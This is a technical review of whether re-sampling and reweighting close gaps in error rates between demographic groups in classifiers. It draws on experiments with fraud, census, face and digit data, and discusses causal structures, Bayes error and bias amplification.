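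ACASA also produced smaller gaps than full balancing on the COMPAS records of criminal reoffending, with sex as the protected attribute. Most of the improvement came from the first change to the cell sizes. When the researchers then set separate thresholds for men and women, ACASA gave better predictions than the original data, while full balancing sometimes gave worse ones.

All these methods need enough real cases in each cell. In another simulation, Ma and colleagues reduced the positives in group B from 1,500 to 30, and balancing gave erratic results near the lower end. Artificial cases generated from the same 30 people add no independent information about the population. As positives became scarcer, the unbalanced model's TPR gap first grew and then shrank. It shrank because the model began to miss positives in both groups, so a very poor classifier can have a small gap.

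### When prevalence really differs

If positives from one group are rare only because data collection missed them, re-sampling towards the population's true proportions corrects the sample. If prevalence really differs between groups, balancing trains the model for a population unlike the one it will be used on. Balancing can still close a gap in error rates, but it may make predictions worse for one group.

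A difference in prevalence alone leaves a group-blind model's error rates equal across groups, but Pfohl and colleagues show that this does not hold for a group-aware model. Suppose two groups of equal size both have the features of the harder group in the Gaussian example, and 50% of the first group and 27% of the second are positive. A group-aware model sets the threshold at 0 for the first group and at 1 for the second, so their FNRs are 31% and 69%. The Kamiran and Calders weights give both groups a prevalence of 38%, which moves both thresholds to 0.47. Both groups then have an FNR of 49% and an FPR of 17%. Balancing closes the gaps in both error rates, but the model now misses 49% of the positives in the first group, up from 31%.

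Ionescu and colleagues measured this drawback in their 3,000 repetitions. Each repetition drew 10,000 people for each of six conditions. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the people and had a prevalence of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's prevalence was always about 10%. They trained six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network, with and without the weights. Every model received the group as an input.

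When group A was a minority with the higher prevalence, the weights reduced the FNR gap under logistic regression from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three quarters of this reduction came from a 6-point rise in the minority's FNR, and the rest from fewer missed cases in the majority. A small gap remained because the simulation gives both groups the same overall distribution of features, so when prevalence is unequal, the features of the positives differ slightly between the groups.

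The higher FNR means the weighted model missed about 82 more positive cases per 10,000 members of the minority. It also raised about 72 fewer false alarms, so it flagged about 154 fewer minority members per 10,000. The extra misses and avoided false alarms nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. The change was less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and condition.

Weighting mainly harmed small groups, because it moves each group's prevalence towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the majority's. The higher-prevalence group's FNR rose by only 2 points when that group was the majority, but by 3.9 to 6.2 points across the six classifiers when it was the minority. With a higher-prevalence minority, the decision tree had almost no FNR gap before weighting, and the weights created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

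The weights cut the minority's FNR by 11.2 points when the minority had the lower prevalence, but had almost no effect when prevalence was equal.

These simulations assume correct labels. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, its recorded prevalence there is too low, and Ionescu and colleagues note that weighting may partly correct this error. They also warn that the results may differ when the model is not given group membership but can infer it from other features.

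### Four causal structures

Schrouff and colleagues examine why balancing works on some tasks but fails on others that look similar. They draw each task as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Their "group" can be a protected attribute or something like a photograph's background, and a hidden common cause links it to the label. They want a model that performs equally well when this link changes or disappears.

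They divide the features into parts that are related only to the label, parts related only to the group, and entangled features, which depend on group and label together. In photographs of bears, the animal's shape could relate only to the species and the snow only to the setting, while the colour of the fur could depend on both. The four graphs are:

- The label influences some features and the group influences others. Nothing else links them except the hidden common cause, so the link between label and group is purely spurious.
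- The features influence the label, as when the text of a review affects whether readers find it helpful. The link between label and group is again spurious.
- The label influences the features, but a second hidden factor also affects them and is related to both label and group.
- The label influences the features, and some of the features are entangled.

Balancing provably succeeds when two conditions hold. Within each class, the label-related features must have the same distribution in every group, and after balancing, the remaining features must add no information about the label. The first condition rules out differences in class separability between groups in the features that should drive the prediction. The purely spurious graph in the list's first entry satisfies both.

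### The digit experiments

Schrouff and colleagues tested three of the graphs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, which stood for the group. In the unbalanced data, 95% of the images in one class had red noise, compared with 10% in the other. They then tested the models on images whose colour had no link to the class:

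| Training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the link | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely spurious link, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Purely spurious link, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Second hidden factor, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Entangled feature, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well when the link between colour and class was purely spurious. The unbalanced model had relied on the colour, but after balancing, the colour no longer helped to predict the class. A further test could not recover the colour from the balanced model's internal representation of the image.

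The second hidden factor was the position of a green cross, which the researchers placed at the top left or top right. The position was related to the class, but they balanced only on class and colour. The model could still use the cross, and its accuracy fell by 12 points when the position became random. A medical dataset could have the same problem if sicker patients were more often scanned on one type of machine and nobody recorded which type each hospital used.

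In the entangled case, the noise was red only if both the label and the group had the value 0. Every positive in the training data therefore had blue noise, which made red a reliable sign of a negative. Balancing did not change this, because re-sampling cannot supply a combination that never occurs in the data. In the test images the colour depended on the group alone, so half the positives had red noise, and the model misclassified all of them. Part of this failure comes from the change in how colour was assigned between training and test.

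A smaller example from Schrouff and colleagues has no such change. The label and group are two independent coin tosses, and the only feature, x, is 1 if either of them is 1. All four cells are the same size, so there is nothing to balance. The probability of a positive is 2/3 when x is 1 and zero when x is 0, so a classifier with a 50% threshold flags everyone with x = 1. It finds every positive in both groups, but its FPR is 0% in group 0 and 100% in group 1. The entangled feature creates an extreme separability disparity because it separates the classes perfectly in group 0 but is always 1 in group 1, where it carries no information about the label.

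The researchers also tried balancing on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect blond hair. About half of the women have blond hair, compared with 7% of the men. Balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Starting from a network trained on a large image collection raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%. Based on further tests, Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another hidden factor caused the remaining gap.

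### How balancing can interfere with later regularisation

For the review graph, Schrouff and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether readers would find Amazon reviews helpful. They marked the group by adding one of two endings to common words such as "the" and "my". When they balanced the data on both label and group, the model's accuracy was similar with the link (57.4%) and without it (58.3%). When they balanced only the classes, accuracy was 65.8% with the link and 55.8% without it. The jointly balanced model was more stable, but it did not make the best use of the text.

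Balancing can create a relation between group and writing quality where none existed. Suppose half the reviews in each of two equally large groups are well written. In the favoured group, readers find all the well-written reviews helpful and half of the others. In the other group, they find half of the well-written reviews helpful and none of the rest. The share of helpful reviews is therefore 75% in the favoured group and 25% in the other, and balancing changes both to 50%. This gives more weight to the other group's helpful reviews, all of which are well written. The share of well-written reviews rises to 67% in that group and falls to 33% in the favoured one.

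Balancing can interfere with regularisation, here a training penalty that discourages predictions from varying with the group. In the original data, a model can satisfy the penalty and still use writing quality, but balancing makes writing quality related to the group, so the penalty then discourages the model from using it. In the review experiment, the penalty made accuracy stable across different strengths of the link when models were trained on the original data. On balanced data, moderate penalties made accuracy less stable, and overall accuracy was lower than on the original data at similar penalty strengths.

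In the digit experiments, a penalty that compared groups within each class had mixed effects. It made little difference after balancing had removed a purely spurious link. With entangled noise, it greatly improved worst-group accuracy, since the shape of the digit still provided a clean signal. With the second hidden factor, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance level, probably because the model then relied on the green cross alone. Schrouff and colleagues therefore advise against balancing by default without first working out how the data arose.

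### Which differences balancing repairs

| Difference between groups | Effect of balancing | Conditions and costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only, group-blind model | No gap in error rates to close | Positives and negatives have the same feature distributions across groups | Pfohl and colleagues |
| Prevalence, group-aware model | Closes or narrows the FNR gap | FNR rises in the higher-prevalence group, most of all if it is small | Ionescu and colleagues |
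| Size or prevalence, with different class-conditional distributions | Can narrow the TPR gap, but usually not to zero | Enough real cases in every cell, and the disadvantaged group's positives concentrated near the boundary | Ma and colleagues |
| Purely spurious link, label influences features | Removes the model's reliance on the link | No entangled features and no second hidden factor | Schrouff and colleagues |
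| Purely spurious link, features influence label | Makes accuracy more stable but lower than it could be | Can interfere with a later penalty | Schrouff and colleagues |
| Second hidden factor | Leaves the link through that factor | Controlling for the factor requires a record of it | Schrouff and colleagues |
| Entangled features | Leaves the dependence on the group | Other features must provide a clean signal | Schrouff and colleagues |
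| More class overlap in one group | Leaves the overlap unchanged | Holds for any cell weights and any amount of data | Ma and colleagues |

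## Experiments on fraud data with a planted separability gap

In most real datasets, groups differ in size, prevalence and class-conditional distribution at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference causes a gap in error rates. Pombal and colleagues added invented groups to real bank data so that they could introduce one kind of difference at a time and measure its effect.

### Invented groups in real applications

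The data come from a large European bank and contain more than 500,000 online account applications made over eight months, of which about 1% were fraudulent. The researchers trained models on the first six months and tested them on the last two, as a bank would have to do in practice.

For each experiment, the researchers added a column assigning every applicant to group A or group B, and other columns as needed. They generated these columns randomly, so they made ten versions of the data for each condition. On every version they trained six kinds of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, and LightGBM. The last two build a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tried 50 settings of each model, both with and without the group column as an input.

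They set each model's threshold at an overall false positive rate of 5% and divided group A's error rates by group B's. They counted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, following a rule of thumb from American employment law. For each version of the data, they plotted the setting that caught the most fraud, because a bank would probably choose it. They show the gaps in plots without listing the values, so the directions of the effects are clearer than their sizes.

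### Differences in size and fraud rate

The simplest experiment assigned applicants to groups at random, so the groups differed only in size. Group A made up 50%, 90% or 99% of the applicants. The models were fair on average in all three cases, but when the group sizes were very unequal, the results varied widely between the ten versions, and some models were clearly unfair to one group or the other.

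This variation arises partly because small groups contain few fraudsters. If the applications were spread evenly over the eight months, the two test months would contain about 125,000 of them. A group with 1% of the applicants would then have about 1,250 members in the test data, including 12 or 13 fraudsters, so one more missed fraud would raise its FNR by about 8 percentage points. A bank that audits a small group once could therefore find a gap that a fresh sample would reverse.

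In the next experiment, group A had two or four times group B's fraud rate. Group A ended up with a higher FPR and a lower FNR, so its genuine applicants fared worse while its fraudsters were more likely to be caught. The identity that links FPR to prevalence, precision (PPV) and TPR helps to make sense of this. Dividing it for group A by the same identity for group B gives

FPR_A / FPR_B = [p_A/(1 − p_A)] / [p_B/(1 − p_B)] × [(1 − PPV_A)/PPV_A] / [(1 − PPV_B)/PPV_B] × (1 − FNR_A)/(1 − FNR_B)

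The first factor compares the odds of fraud, the second the number of false alarms per fraud caught, and the third the share of fraud caught. If A's odds of fraud are twice B's and precision is equal, the FPRs can match only if the model catches half as large a share of the fraud in A as in B. A model with access to group membership instead uses membership of A as a sign of fraud and flags more of A's members, which raises their FPR and lowers their FNR.

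A perfectly calibrated model, whose scores match the real probability of fraud, would also show these opposite movements, because the same features indicate a higher probability of fraud in a group with more of it. Pombal and colleagues, however, interpret the movements as a sign of poor calibration in group A.

Equalising the fraud rates was enough to balance the error rates, and so was hiding the group from the model. Both measures work because the researchers linked the invented groups only to the label, so the class-conditional distributions are the same in both groups.

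### A gap in how easily fraud can be detected

For the separability experiment, the researchers kept group sizes and fraud rates equal and added two more features, x₁ and x₂. They drew the values from four two-dimensional normal distributions, one for each combination of group and class, and made the classes overlap more in group A than in group B.

This time both error rates were higher for group A, with the models wrongly flagging more of its genuine applicants and missing more of its fraud. The first factor in the identity is 1 because the groups have equal fraud rates. The last factor is below 1 because the models catch a smaller share of A's fraud, and by itself it would give A the lower FPR. The middle factor must therefore be large enough to outweigh the last.

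The invented bank from the start of this report has the same pattern. Its classifier raises 27 false alarms while catching 80 frauds among older applicants, and 63 false alarms while catching 60 frauds among younger ones. The younger group has 3.1 times as many false alarms per fraud caught and 0.75 times the TPR. Multiplying the two gives the FPR ratio of about 2.3.

The overlap that Pombal and colleagues planted in x₁ and x₂ causes the gap. They trace the gap to this difference in precision, which they also measured for LightGBM. But precision is calculated from the same counts as the error rates, so the identity describes how the gap is made up without explaining what caused it.

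Wrong labels can also lower a group's precision, so low precision alone does not prove such overlap. In another experiment, the researchers relabelled genuine applicants in group A as frauds, in the training data only, until the group's apparent fraud rate doubled. The models had lower precision in group A, and the FPR gap was larger than when the group really had twice as much fraud. In the reverse experiment, group A did have twice as much fraud, and the researchers relabelled some of its frauds as genuine until the recorded rates matched. These models tended to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups.

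The separability gap also changed which algorithm looked fairest. Random forests were the most robust in the other experiments, but here they were the most unfair and the most variable. Logistic regression, too, had more balanced FPRs when one group had twice the fraud rate than when the groups differed in separability. An algorithm's fairness under one kind of group difference therefore did not reliably predict its fairness under another. Pombal and colleagues do not explain the reversal for random forests. It may occur because a random forest considers only a random selection of features at each step, which could limit its use of a single group column but not of two highly informative features.

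### Why hiding the group increased the FPR gap

Hiding the group had balanced the error rates when only the fraud rates differed. With the separability gap, it made the difference in FPR worse. The Gaussian example suggests why. Suppose that both groups are the same size and have the same low fraud rate, and that the bank again accepts an overall FPR of 5%:

| Model | FPR, harder group | FPR, easier group | FNR, harder group | FNR, easier group | Fraud caught overall |
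|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group hidden | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63% | 25% | 56% |
| Group known | 6.7% | 3.3% | 69% | 12% | 59% |

A model without access to group membership has to use the same threshold on x for both groups, here 0.84. A value of 0.84 multiplies the odds of fraud by about 12 in the easier group but only by 2.3 in the harder one. The model therefore flags many people in the harder group on weak evidence.

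A model that knows the group can require equally strong evidence of fraud in both groups by setting the threshold at 1 in the harder group and 0.33 in the easier one. A value at either threshold multiplies the odds of fraud by 2.7. The ratio of the harder group's FPR to the easier group's then falls from about nine to two.

Unlike the FPR gap, the FNR gap grows when the model is given the group, from 38 percentage points to 57, because the model misses more fraud in the harder group and much less in the easier one. Pombal and colleagues report only that hiding the group worsened the FPR disparity. Where missed positives cause the most harm, as in disease screening, hiding the group could look like an improvement on the same data.

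The paper does not test re-sampling on the data with the planted gap. It notes that equalising the fraud rates would not help there because the rates are already equal. This is correct, but it follows from how the data were built, not from an experiment.

### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

The bank's records are private, so Jesus and colleagues generated similar data for other researchers to use. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial records and another learns to tell them from real ones. They selected 30 features and, to protect the applicants, added noise to the real records before training. They trained 70 generators with different settings and chose among them mainly by how well a model trained and tested on the generated data could detect fraud.

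At an FPR of 5%, models caught 75.4% of the fraud in the original data but only about 55% in data from the best generator. Most features also correlated slightly less strongly with fraud in the generated data. The artificial frauds therefore overlap more with genuine applications than the real ones did, even before anyone plants a difference between groups.

The suite consists of six datasets with one million applications each. In this table, the younger applicants, who are the majority in the base dataset, come first in each pair:

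| Dataset | Group sizes | Fraud rates | Planted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | None |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | None |
| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | None |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Make fraud easier to detect in the first group |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% in training, 1.5% / 1.5% in testing | None |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1% | As in Variant III during training, but no advantage in testing |

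Variant III has about 5,500 frauds in each group, so neither group lacks positive examples. Jesus and colleagues planted the gap as Pombal and colleagues had, by adding two columns of normally distributed values whose means depend on both the group and the label.

The other features come from the same generator as the base dataset. If they already make fraud easier to detect at some ages than at others, Variant III keeps that difference. The total gap may therefore be larger or smaller than the planted one, and measuring the planted part requires comparing models with and without the two added columns.

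Variant V has the same planted gap in the first six months, but the added columns lose their advantage in the last two. Jesus and colleagues compare this to fraudsters who learn which signals give them away and change their behaviour. A model trained on the early months relies on signals that no longer work when the bank deploys the model. One possible response is to drop these unstable features.

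### Results for 100 LightGBM models

Jesus and colleagues trained LightGBM with 100 settings on each dataset. They call these models "fairness-blind" because nothing in the training discouraged unequal error rates, not because they hid the applicants' ages. They measured the share of fraud caught at an overall FPR of 5% and divided the lower group FPR by the higher one.

On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had an FPR ratio of about 0.3, so genuine applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely to be refused as younger ones. The variants changed the picture in several ways:

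- Variant I produced many fairer models, although the ratios varied more.
- Variant II was about as unfair as the base dataset. This surprised the researchers, because its fraud rates differ by a factor of almost five instead of two.
- Variant III allowed the models to catch more fraud, thanks to the added features, but they were no fairer than on the base dataset.
- Variant IV made models catch less fraud than Variant II did, because the pattern in the training months did not continue.
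- Variant V led to a much larger drop in performance compared with Variant III, with no gain in fairness.

The comparison between Variants I and III is the most informative about separability. Both have a fraud rate of 1.1% in each group, yet only Variant I gave many fairer models. Neither unequal fraud rates nor unequal group sizes can explain the gap in Variant III, since its groups are equal in both. But the two variants also differ in group size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the planted features.

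Unlike Variant III, Variant V has no planted advantage in its test months, but the models were no fairer there. They may have kept applying a rule they learned while the advantage existed, or the original 30 features may have caused the unfairness. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

Pombal and colleagues had repeated their experiment ten times with new random draws of the planted columns, but the researchers did not. They found that the models that did best on the base dataset often did not do best on the other variants, especially where the data changed over time. If a bank picks a model on one year's data, another model may therefore be both fairer and more accurate the following year.

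### The re-sampling trial that nobody has published

Jesus and colleagues write that re-sampling to balance prevalence and group size is "ineffective" on Variant III because both are already balanced. They ran no re-sampling on it, so the claim rests on how they constructed the dataset. That is enough to support it for balancing, because the Kamiran and Calders weights are all 1, so they leave the data unchanged.

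The researchers set the threshold after training, at the point where the overall FPR is 5%, which cancels any effect that only moves a shared threshold. For example, counting every fraud 90 times would make a model flag far more people at its usual threshold, but resetting the threshold brings the overall FPR back to 5%.

Unequal weights could still change the result for a group-aware model. In the Gaussian example, doubling the weight of the harder group's negatives and then resetting the threshold gives both groups an FPR of 5%. The FPR ratio, the suite's fairness measure, would then be a perfect 1, but the model would miss 74% of the fraud in the harder group, up from 69%, and 9% in the easier one. Re-sampling could therefore appear to solve the problem in Variant III if nobody checked the FNR.

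As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested re-sampling or any other standard fairness method on Variant III or V. The closest results come from two studies of a different kind of model, spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses. Neither study compared its model with and without a fairness method.

Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues, in *Exploring Neural Joint Activity in Spiking Neural Networks for Fraud Detection*, assigned several output neurons to each class. For Variant III they report an FPR ratio of 0.98 between the age groups and a TPR of 41.8% at an FPR of 5%. For Variant V the figures are 0.99 and 35.0%. These ratios are far better than LightGBM's 0.3 on the base dataset, but the paper reports fairness and fraud detection as separate benchmarks, so the best ratio and the best TPR may come from different settings of the network. On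 the base dataset, the spiking network caught 42.8% of the fraud and LightGBM caught 51.8%. Without the FNR in each age group, we cannot tell whether the network reduced the separability gap or shifted errors from one kind to the other.

The second study reports much higher detection rates, but its figures are inconsistent. In *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nasif, Jahin and Mridha (2025) trained a similar network using an automatic search for good settings. Their preferred version caught 60.1% of the fraud in Variant III at a stated FPR of 2.5%, and 85.3% in Variant V at 4.5%. Yet they state that the network cleared 75.3% of genuine applicants in Variant III and 55.2% in Variant V, which implies FPRs of 24.7% and 44.8%, about ten times the stated ones. The stated FPRs seem to have a misplaced decimal point, so the results cannot count as detection rates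 at an FPR of 5%. Nasif and colleagues also chose not to re-sample, and they do not list the FPR ratio for each variant.

Researchers have tested re-sampling on the other data in this family. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) cut all four cells of the base dataset to the size of the smallest, which left 1,332 cases in each from a training set of 900,000. They then compared how often models flagged older and younger applicants, which tests demographic parity, not error rates. With logistic regression, the ratio of the flagging rates fell from 53 to 1.2.

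That improvement is hard to interpret. The unbalanced model caught almost no fraud, so its ratio of 53 depends on a few flagged applicants. The balanced model's reported figures are a precision of 77% and a TPR and accuracy of 76%, which are possible together only if about half the test cases were frauds. At the real fraud rate of 1.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 3%.

*Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) is closer to the original experiments. It tested re-sampling and reweighing on real account-opening data, but without a planted gap. Other researchers combined fraud data with deliberately corrupted labels. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2024) compared methods that re-sample cases, change labels or remove features, and *GFLC* (2025) used Variant II, where the groups differ in fraud rates. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer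 for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) covers only the base dataset. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) uses all five variants to test whether fraud detectors cope with changing data, but it does not compare error rates between groups.

The missing trial would need little new software, because *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) provides an open toolkit with the Bank Account Fraud datasets and 15 methods for training and adjusting models. A useful test on Variant III would repeat the random draw of the planted columns, run each method with and without age as an input, and report both FPR and FNR for each group. Running the same models without the two planted columns would show how much of the gap existed before they were added.

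## How training widens a gap, and when extra sampling narrows it

Real datasets have no planted columns that researchers can remove to see how much of a gap disappears. If a classifier is wrong about 30% of one group and 20% of another, part of the ten-point difference may come from overlap between the classes and part from what the model failed to learn. Re-sampling can reduce only the second part.

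### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply a standard breakdown of prediction error to the difference between groups. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training the same kind of model on each. For people in group a with features x, the optimal prediction is the more likely label given x and a. The main prediction is the one that most of the trained models make. Three quantities follow:

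- Noise is the error rate of the optimal prediction.
- Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 if they agree.
- Variance is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction.

Averaging over everyone in a group gives its expected error, and subtracting one group from the other gives the gap:

error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

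For squared error, these terms are plain averages. When a prediction is either right or wrong, the terms need weights, because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right by luck. Suppose 70% of the people with certain features are positive, and 80% of the models classify them as positive. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%, although noise (30%) and variance (20%) add up to 50%. The formula corrects for this by multiplying the noise by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The unweighted noise is the Bayes error, but this weight makes the noise term depend on the learner too.

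Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it has more information, or more bias or variance, than the optimal classifier. The optimal classifier has no bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise. Without more information, only added errors can cancel that difference. In the Gaussian example, the whole 24-point gap comes from the difference in noise.

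Bias is the extra error from a model too rigid to fit a group well. Variance is the extra error from limited data, and it can be larger when a group's features are more widely spread. Re-sampling can change both, but not the noise in the real population, which depends on the class-conditional distributions and the true prevalence.

Noise, or Bayes error, depends on prevalence as well as overlap. Predicting negative for everyone gives an error rate equal to the prevalence, so the Bayes error can never exceed the prevalence. In the American census records that Chen and colleagues use, 30% of men but only 10% of women earn more than $50,000 a year. One estimation method gave a Bayes error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. The lower figures for women do not show that the features separate high and low earners better among women.

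### What more data would change

Variance shrinks as the training set grows. To estimate how much of a gap would go with it, Chen and colleagues train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error_a(n) = α_a × n^(−β_a) + δ_a

Here n is the number of training cases from the group, α_a and β_a describe how the error falls as n grows, and δ_a is the level it approaches, which consists of the Bayes error and any bias that would remain with unlimited data.

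On the census records, a random forest that did not receive sex as an input missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women (the false negative rate, or FNR). It wrongly classed 11% of the other men and 3% of the other women as high earners (the false positive rate, or FPR). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the FNR gap by 40%. Judging by the fitted curves, unlimited data would leave an FNR gap of about 4 percentage points and an FPR gap of about 8, so collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the FPR gap.

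Book reviews gave a different result. The task was to predict a reader's rating from the text of the review, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors, but both error curves levelled off at about 0.001. When the researchers kept the number of reviews of male authors at 1,939 and increased the number for female authors from a tenth of that to the same number, the error for female authors fell well below that for male authors. This is good evidence that a shortage of data caused the gap, although a final error of 0.001 is hard to believe because it would mean that the text predicts ratings almost perfectly.

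In a third dataset, of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error in predicting deaths among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not help, so the researchers recommended recording more information about each patient.

Such extrapolations are fragile. In a simulation with known Bayes errors, Chen and colleagues found it hard to recover those errors from the fitted curves. Two curves of this form can also cross twice, so a gap that narrows over the training-set sizes a researcher can test may widen at larger ones.

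### Difficulty amplification

Groups that share a model can also affect each other's errors. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measure this by comparing two gaps. The estimated disparity is the difference in accuracy between two models, each trained and tested on one group. The observed disparity is the difference in accuracy between the same groups when one model trains on both. Their ratio is the amplification factor:

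k = observed disparity / estimated disparity

A factor above 1 means that joint training widens the gap.

Bell and Sagun built test tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into categories. In one task, the easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group of carnivores and other medium-sized mammals. The model had to put flowers and carnivores in one class and the two remaining categories in the other. The groups were the same size and had the same mix of classes.

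After training on both groups together, ResNet-18, a widely used image network, classified every training image correctly. But it was less accurate on new images from the hard group than a network trained on that group alone, even though it had trained on twice as many images. Bell and Sagun attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

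Across 30 such tasks, the factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network. LeNet may have narrowed the gap only because it learned too little to do well on either group. The amplification for ResNet-18 is modest and, given the wide margin, not very certain.

Several design choices changed the factor for ResNet-18. Widening the network lowered the factor almost to 1. During training, the factor peaked at about 1.2 and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early can leave a larger gap. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had almost no effect. When the researchers penalized how sharply the output changes with the input, the factor fell below 1 at every setting they tried. The images stayed the same throughout, so class overlap cannot explain these changes.

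In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derive the same ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients. In their theory, joint training can amplify a gap even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no spurious link. An intermediate penalty or training time can sometimes prevent this, but some gaps persist however many parameters the model has. They measure error against the true function instead of the noisy labels, which leaves out label noise. In this theory, even a gap between separately trained models therefore comes from learning, so such a gap does not prove that the groups differ in Bayes error.

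*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses "bias amplification" differently, to mean that a model makes certain predictions for a group more often than the training data would suggest. Hall and colleagues found that this happens mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class. Their measure starts from a link between group and label, whereas Bell and Sagun removed that link from the CIFAR-100 tasks.

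### Balanced photographs of faces and homes

Bell and Sagun repeated the comparison on FairFace, a collection of about 98,000 face photographs that annotators had sorted by appearance into seven racial groups and nine age bands. The researchers cut the groups to equal size, gave each the same age distribution, and trained ResNet-18 to predict the age band.

The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled as Black. Compared with separate training, joint training on balanced data widened the accuracy gap between these faces and other groups in all but one comparison. For faces labelled as white, joint training narrowed every gap.

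The Dollar Street dataset contains photographs of household objects from around the world and records each household's income. Bell and Sagun made the four income quartiles equal in size and trained a small network to recognise 138 kinds of object. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest quartile and each of the others. This test is weaker evidence because the researchers could not match the mix of objects across quartiles. The network also used features learned from ImageNet, an image collection that under-represents many parts of the world. Bell and Sagun argue that this under-representation could explain a gap between income groups, but not why joint training widens it.

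### More data or more weight for the worst-served group

The FairFace researchers had removed some photographs of faces labelled as Black to balance the dataset. When they put these back, that group had about 1.6 times as many images as each other group, and its accuracy gap narrowed against every other group. In another run, they kept the data balanced but made each of the group's images twice as likely to appear in a training batch. This also narrowed the gaps, but by less.

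These are the strongest results against the claim that re-sampling is always useless once a dataset is balanced. They are consistent with the proof that re-sampling leaves the overlap between classes unchanged. Doubling the weight of this group's photographs makes the network's mistakes on them count for more during training, though it does not make a 29-year-old's face easier to tell from a 31-year-old's. Joint training had widened the group's gaps beyond what separate training produced, so a better fit could narrow them.

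New photographs probably helped more than extra weight because they also reduce variance. Bell and Sagun plot the gaps but not each group's accuracy in these runs, so some of the narrowing may reflect worse results for other groups. Bell and Sagun suggest both approaches for further work.

### Sampling by difficulty

If some cases are harder to learn than others, it makes sense to try sampling by difficulty instead of frequency. Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, test this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with image classes rather than demographic groups. Each class has the same number of images, yet ResNet-18 recognised 95% of the motorcycles in CIFAR-100 and only 51% of the boys.

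The method scores each image by how far the network's output for the correct class exceeds its highest output for any wrong class, averaged over training. A low score means the image is hard. The method then enlarges the harder classes and removes the easiest images from the easier classes.

The effect depended heavily on what the researchers added to the hard classes. Copies, and blends of neighbouring images made with SMOTE, had little effect and sometimes widened the gaps. Real images that the researchers had held back worked well, as did artificial images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), especially when the researchers picked the hardest ones. At best, these reduced the difference in recall between easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Recall, which corresponds to the TPR, is the share of a class that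 the network recognises.

Average recall and precision stayed about the same or rose slightly, but differences in precision between classes grew. A network trained on more images of boys labels more images as boys, correctly and incorrectly, so the gain in recall is partly a change of threshold. Enlarging a whole demographic group while keeping its ratio of positives to negatives does not have this direct effect, so the result may not apply there. It is also unclear why copies did so little here when extra weight helped on FairFace. A search that tests each change on held-out cases, like the adaptive augmentation of Ma and colleagues, at least shows when added cases are not helping.

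### Why averaging models can widen a gap

Reducing variance improves accuracy, but the harder group may gain less than the easier one. Schweighofer and colleagues show this with deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points.

Ensembles of ten networks outperformed their individual members on all 15 tasks tested, which involved faces and chest X-rays, but the gains were uneven. When the task was to tell whether a face in FairFace was under 40, accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women grew by 1.7 points because the TPR rose for men and stayed the same for women. The gap shrank in some other tasks. When the networks predicted gender, for instance, the TPR gap between age groups fell by 0.7 points.

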